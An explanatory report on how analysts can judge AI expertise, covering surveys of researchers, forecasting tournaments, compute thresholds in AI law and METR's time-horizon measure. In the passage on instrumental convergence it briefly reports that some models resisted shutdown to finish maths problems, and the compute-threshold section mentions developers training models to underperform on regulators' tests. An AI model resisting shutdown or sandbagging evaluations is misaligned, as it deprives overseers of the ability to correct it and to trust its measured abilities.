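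Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows the share who chose one of the two lowest steps, meaning they had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | What it means | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0% | 0% |
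| Logistic regression | A simple formula for sorting items into two classes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of mapping which variables depend directly on which others | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
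| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Explained below | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. An AI agent told to cure a disease and one told to sell more shoes are both more likely to succeed if they keep running, if they get more money and computing power, and if nobody changes their goals. A capable enough planner might therefore seek these things without being told to. The models that resisted shutdown to finish their maths problems were a mild example, though new instructions were enough to remove that subgoal. People who worry about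 AI risk find the idea important because it suggests that a system could become dangerous even if its task were harmless.

The abstract of Field's paper mistakenly gives a more dramatic figure, that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. According to his results section, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more, because some of the 63% knew only the term. An analyst who read only the abstract might tell a minister that four in five AI experts had never heard of the idea.

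Even the correct figures may measure vocabulary more than understanding. Almost anyone who has trained a model has minimized its average error on the training data, yet 43% of respondents barely recognised the name for this. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and nobody tested them as the physicists tested Collins.

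The safety researchers rated themselves slightly lower than other respondents on machine learning, especially on Markov random fields. Field thinks this is because they care more about future systems than existing ones. His occupation percentages fit 86 answers rather than 111, which would make eight respondents safety researchers. Most of them came from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. A sample this small and mostly from one programme can't show how much machine learning other safety researchers know.

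### Does ignorance explain scepticism?

Field found that respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could always switch it off and that the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. The first group knew less about AI safety, and Field suggests that their scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

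There is some evidence for this. Only 15% of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the others. But the link was weaker elsewhere. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And safety researchers both know the terms and worry about the risks, so including even a few of them would produce some correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

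Field's reading experiment is a better test of his explanation. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not discuss extinction. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have changed more minds than the article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to be confident that the texts had any effect. But the test was weak, because each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text.

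Many respondents also held opinions that don't fit neatly into either cluster. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These percentages may not hold for AI researchers in general, since people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

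Public arguments between well-informed people are another reason to doubt that reading would settle much. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first version December 2025) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. Several language models broke each guest's argument into premises, sorted these into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values, and then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts.

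One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both already know the basics of the subject, consider human extinction unacceptable, and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

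The method is limited because podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and because the models had to infer at least one unstated premise for about three quarters of the conclusions. Human coders checked the arguments of thirty speakers. But if Koçak and colleagues are right that specialists mainly disagree about the future, an analyst needs to know how well specialists predict it.

### The 2022 tournament

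Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups, experts and superforecasters. The experts worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and two analysts had classified them by their publications and careers. The superforecasters were generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Most of that record comes from contests about geopolitics, according to the institute's white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

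The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes. The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was widest on AI.

Part of the gap between the two groups may reflect which experts took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Commenters on the announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who signed up were unusually open to strange ideas.

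The form of the question can also affect estimates. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought experts who had already considered the subject would be less affected, but the tournament didn't test this. Readers should probably not treat the difference between 6% and 1% as a precise measurement.

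The organisers paid participants for persuading each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people forecasting the distant future had little fear of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast, so they may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

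Participants also gave more ordinary reasons. They had to argue in written comment threads, and one, on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply. In a later project by the institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. The worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

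### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
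| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, but the experts were less wrong. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But multiplying them is only fair if the outcomes were independent, and all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If the four are treated as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by closer to 3 to 1.

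The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the climate questions. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, when the true amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. They may know something useful about AI that superforecasters don't, or specialists may tend to expect more from the technology they study.

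Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the existing trend. These rules worked well because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians were no more accurate than extending the trend.

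The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters had different views about the risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Someone who trusts the best short-term forecasters therefore has no particular reason to be more or less worried. Goldman hoped that track records would help novices choose between experts, but these track records help very little with the most important question, which is how large the risks by 2100 are.

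Large surveys of AI researchers show the same tendency to underestimate AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 researchers didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although AI could perhaps already do it at the time of the survey. Their median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys. The respondents had published AI research, but their technical knowledge didn't prevent them from being badly surprised by progress in their own field.

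### The 2026 expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began questioning a standing panel about AI every month. Its experts are a much broader group than Field's. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors, and 76 people from industry, as well as economists and policy researchers. The institute's report *Wave 2* (2025) draws on 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. More than half were therefore closer to analysts than to technical specialists, so a headline about what "AI experts" on this panel believe may mostly describe the views of people who have never trained a model.

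The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which covers the first three rounds, reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. If technical training gave people a very different view of AI's future, the computer scientists' forecasts should have stood out. But agreement doesn't show that the forecasts were right, and people who follow the same news may reach the same answers whatever their training.

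The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round of forecasts from April and May 2026 that included a question about AGI. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that did happen, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

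People who quote these dates could easily leave out the condition that AGI arrives at all, as the institute's own heading does. An expert who held exactly the median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance that it ever arrives. The same expert would give a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 if AGI arrives at all, so their overall odds would reach 50% in about the late 2050s.

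The institute itself has misinterpreted the answers to one of its questions. An early round asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. These are different, because someone who expects 60 out of 100 panelists to choose "slow" may be almost certain that progress will be slow. Readers on a forum spotted the problem, and the institute corrected its report.

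Forecasts about programming can be checked sooner than forecasts about AGI, and one already looks wrong. In late 2025 the institute asked experts to predict AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the experts were apparently wrong by about four years.

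The test's organisers change the problems over time, however, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025. Later sets may be harder, but the institute says the forecast question will now resolve at 33% or more regardless. A reader added that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. Earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one. The experts' forecast was still too low, but a difference of three problems is weaker evidence than it seems when expressed in percentages. They may also have forecast too low on METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete, since a new model came close to their forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had finished.

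Superforecasters were more sceptical of AI risk than experts in 2022, but they no longer seem to be. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round from May and June 2026 in which superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts. Superforecasters may have learned from being wrong. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did. But the change also comes partly from who counts as an expert, since the 2022 tournament drew heavily on people already worried about existential risk.

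The experts' estimates of a much larger disaster depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. So two people who agree on how dangerous a given system would be could differ fivefold on the danger this century because they expect different rates of progress.

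### Using specialists' forecasts

Suppose a researcher at an AI company tells a minister that AI will do most programming within two years, that people could then lose control of it, and that the government should therefore delay new models. The 2022 tournament gives the minister some reason to take the researcher's view of programming more seriously than a generalist's. She should also ask what would happen if recent trends continued and what the median of many forecasts is, since a single expert is unlikely to predict better than either.

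She has less reason to defer to the researcher about losing control. Many published researchers in Field's survey say they haven't studied the arguments, so it seems worth checking first whether this one has. But specialists who have studied them also disagree, and nobody can yet score their predictions. It would probably be more useful to ask the researcher which steps lead from automated programming to a loss of control, and what they would expect to see by 2030 if they were wrong. If they can't answer the second question, she has little reason to take their view on trust, because their field hasn't earned it.

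None of these studies examined whether specialists give good policy advice, for example on whether to delay new models. The panel did forecast government action, and the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models be closed to foreign nationals. The order didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.

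## Compute thresholds in law: a strategic idea that depended on engineering detail

A government that wants to regulate the riskiest AI models must first define which models those are, usually before anyone has tested them. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and California have done this using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Once a model passes a set number of operations, the compute threshold, its developer has extra duties. An analyst needs only a few simple facts about AI and computer chips to see why this might work, but choosing the number and defining what counts towards it takes much more technical knowledge.

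### The case for regulating compute

Lennart Heim, one of the main advocates of the idea, studied computer engineering before becoming a policy researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He explained the idea in an interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). The compute used to train leading models had been doubling about every six months, and models trained with more compute tended to be more capable, a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law. So anyone who controls access to large amounts of compute has some control over who can build the most capable models.

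Compute is also easier to control than the other things a developer needs. People can copy an algorithm or a data set, but a chip is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one developer is using all of its capacity. Regulators can count chips but would struggle to measure how much better one algorithm is than another. Very few companies make the best chips. Heim thought the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the market for cutting-edge chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. He estimated that fewer than ten data centres could train the largest models, and that regulators could ignore about 99% of all chips, including those in phones.

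*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Heim co-wrote with Brundage and others, added that large training runs are easy to detect because they need big data centres that use a lot of power. Later that year, Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and others made the argument to legal scholars in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

Recognition-level knowledge is enough to follow this argument, and a strategist who had never trained a model could have come up with it. Heim's engineering background was more useful for seeing where it might fail. He said that policymakers "just always love hardware" and expect controls built into chips to work, so he has to tell them how poor computer security is.

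He also saw clearly what was wrong with the 2022 American export rule that Nvidia got around. The rule covered fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the chip's computing speed the same and cut the exchange rate to about 400. Anyone could see that the new chip was legal, but it took an engineer to estimate that the slower connection would put Chinese developers at a disadvantage of only about 10%, or perhaps 30%, in training large models, and that they would gladly accept this.

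### Counting the operations

Laws count compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at top speed. About 1,000 of these chips would need a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at top speed throughout training.

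Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute without knowing anything about the chips. The usual formula is:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

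A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and one with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta published figures close to these for two of its Llama 3 models in 2024.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Only the larger of these two models passes this threshold, though the smaller one would too if its developer used 24 trillion tokens. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models as posing one on other grounds.

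President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, which neither model reaches. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier AI, passed later that year, also uses 10²⁶.

An analyst can do these sums in a minute, but may get the wrong answer without knowing how the model works. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Putting all 400 billion into the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU threshold. But the chips perform only about 3.6 × 10²⁴, well under it. Someone with interactional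 expertise would know to ask whether the developer had published the total number of parameters or the number used for each token.

### Better algorithms

A fixed threshold corresponds to increasingly capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today. If efficiency triples every year, it will take a ninth as much in two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. If efficiency improves sixteenfold every year, it will take 1/256 as much in two years, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/25 of the threshold.

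The slower rate is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Given that interval alone, the compute needed for the dangerous capability after two years could be anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text, and efficiency may improve at a different rate for hacking or biology.

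The sixteenfold rate is a hypothetical fast case. But progress can come in jumps, and one seems to have happened in late 2024.

### Compute spent after pre-training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a huge data set. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, partly through reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

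In Epoch AI's example, a developer that previously spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that it based the tenfold figure on limited data and that the saving depends on the performance test. But if the figure is about right, and efficiency also triples every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years.

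This probably explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, so Epoch AI estimated them, and thought it very likely that GPT-5 had used less compute than GPT-4.5. It expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

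The change weakened a popular argument for thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from the GPT-4 period, had said that the leading language models were consistently those trained with the most compute. But by late 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 escaped regulation, since it could still have exceeded the EU threshold.

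Even specialists' advice can go out of date quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning, a form of post-training, usually used about 1% as much compute, and no more than about 14% in any large model that they knew of. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months.

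The AI Act's introductory text had already said that fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data should count, and California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The lawmakers' broader definition has therefore held up better than the specialists' narrower one. Heim and Koessler also objected that developers fine-tune the same model many times and that measuring it again each time would be impractical. This objection still seems reasonable.

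### Compute at the time of use, and distillation

A developer or user can also make a model more capable after training. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 20% of attempts. If a user lets it try ten times and checks whether each attack works, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, assuming the attempts are independent. Longer reasoning and access to search tools can help too. None of this adds to training compute, so the model stays on the same side of the threshold however much compute its users run it with.

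In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them as part of the 10 trillion tokens on which it trains a 30-billion-parameter model. There are at least three ways to count the smaller model's compute:

| What the regulator counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
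| This, plus running the larger model to write the text | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Both, plus training the larger model | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

The smaller model is far below the EU threshold under the first two ways of counting and far above it under the third. The AI Act's introductory text mentions the production of synthetic data, which suggests the second way. Epoch AI thought it unclear whether the larger model's training should be included. Including it would draw attention to a smaller model that may have inherited dangerous abilities, but it would also catch many small models that had learned only a simple task, such as summarising emails.

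*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists inference-time compute, distillation and fine-tuning as ways to increase a model's capability without crossing a compute threshold. An analyst can learn that these techniques exist from an afternoon of reading. Drafting a rule about them requires interactional expertise, because the drafter has to foresee how a developer will read each phrase. Measuring how much capability a technique adds, as Epoch AI tried to do, requires contributory expertise.

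### Hooker's critique and the reply

The computer scientist Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that none of the policies included a reason for using 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other number. Justifying a number well would require predicting which dangerous abilities appear at which amount of compute, and she argued that researchers are bad at this.

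One of her examples is the separate, lower threshold of 10²³ in the American order for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. One model had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

She also showed that small models often beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, for example, has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but scores worse. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it appears, because the thresholds are based on compute, not size. Falcon's developer reported training it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama, so by the 6ND formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold gap still matters, but it is much smaller than the 22-fold gap in parameters.

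Hooker led a research lab at Cohere, an AI developer, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* repeated her argument to policymakers. Cohere has an interest in how governments regulate models, though this doesn't make her technical points wrong.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some relevant problems but misunderstood what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a very crude guide to risk. It is only loosely related to how well a model predicts text, which is loosely related to what the model can do, which is loosely related to how much harm it might cause. But they wanted a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer inspection. Tests of those models would then determine what safety measures the developer had to take. EU law already uses a similar filter for websites, requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess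 the risks they create.

They also argued that the alternatives are worse filters. A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but a regulator can't test the model's abilities until it exists. Companies might also train a model to do badly on the regulator's tests without making it less capable. Reducing compute to stay under a threshold is less attractive, because with the same algorithms it makes the model worse.

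This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since inspection can clear them. It's less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because they might never be inspected. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only if someone notices it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but if Epoch AI's tenfold estimate is right, a large change came within months.

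### Which way to move the threshold

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, so that it still covers models with the same abilities. But the number of models above any fixed threshold is growing quickly, and regulators might not have enough staff to examine them all, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

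France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

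The AI Act tells the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the reference to hardware efficiency might reflect a misunderstanding. They estimated that renting the chips for 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. If chips become twice as efficient and the price halves, more companies can afford to train such a model, but the model is no more dangerous. Better algorithms do make the same 10²⁵ FLOP produce a more capable model. Someone with only recognition-level knowledge could easily treat both as "progress in AI" and miss the difference.

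Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose, so technical knowledge can't settle the question. If the aim is to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, unless society gets better at defending itself. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models, which may have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as having the second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

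Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, combined with several measures of risk besides compute. This would keep the regulator's workload more predictable. But if most new models became dangerous in the same year, the fixed percentage would be too low, and someone at the regulator would have to notice. Hooker also warned that governments have a severe shortage of technical staff.

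## METR's time horizon: how a measurement changes as it passes from specialists to analysts

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a finished model can do, so analysts also look for direct measures of ability. One of the most widely quoted is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR found that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

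The measure appeals to analysts because it turns test scores into hours, which are easy to understand. But someone who sees only the chart may not know what the hours refer to, or how much they would differ if METR had made other reasonable choices.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, is a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

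METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. If nobody has completed a task, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

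Next, the AI model attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm makes the step from one hour to two as large as the step from eight hours to sixteen. The formula that METR (2026) gave in a March post on its modelling assumptions is equivalent to:

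p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

On its original set of tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.58, which gives the model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour one. The same test results can therefore support a headline figure of nearly five hours or less than half an hour, depending on how much failure the user can accept.

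An agent can succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer whose work resembled the tasks it always failed would find the agent useless.

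### What people lose when they repeat the number

The horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described METR as testing how long AI systems can "autonomously handle difficult real-world tasks", though it later explained that the 16 hours it quoted were human hours and passed on METR's warning about noise. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method correctly but summarises the result as the longest task a model can complete, which leaves out the 50% success rate.

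The phrase "real-world tasks" is also misleading. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Its human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and a person who knew the project would often be faster. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors listed the measure's limitations for METR (2026) and wrote that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer.

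News reports have left out other details. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. But doubling the horizon doesn't make a model twice as good. If Opus 4.5's horizon doubled and β stayed the same, its success rate on four-hour tasks would rise from 53% to 63%.

In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains both numbers. The horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Neither news report said which period its number covered. A minister who read both reports might think that progress had sped up a great deal between February and November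 2026, although both numbers were already in METR's 2025 results.

The same thing happened to a different METR result that month. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in a report on Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Newsroom America wrote that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, which credits AI with the whole increase. If AI had caused 60% of the increase, progress without it would have been 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI would have sped that up by a factor of about 1.4, not two.

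### When will the horizon reach a working month?

Analysts often care less about today's horizon than about when it will reach some important length. METR's authors extrapolated to a working month, which they took as 167 hours. When METR (2026) released the new task set in January, it put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. The number of doublings from there to a working month is

log₂(167 × 60 / 320) ≈ 5.

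METR published three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the data go. The last column shows what each trend implied for November 2026, a year after the release of Opus 4.5.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon reached | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | 92 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | 37 hours |
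| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | 19 hours |

The choice of starting year moves the projected date of a one-working-month horizon by 17 months. METR's correction of March 2026 has a much smaller effect. It fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. Even if Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the projected date would be only one to two months later.

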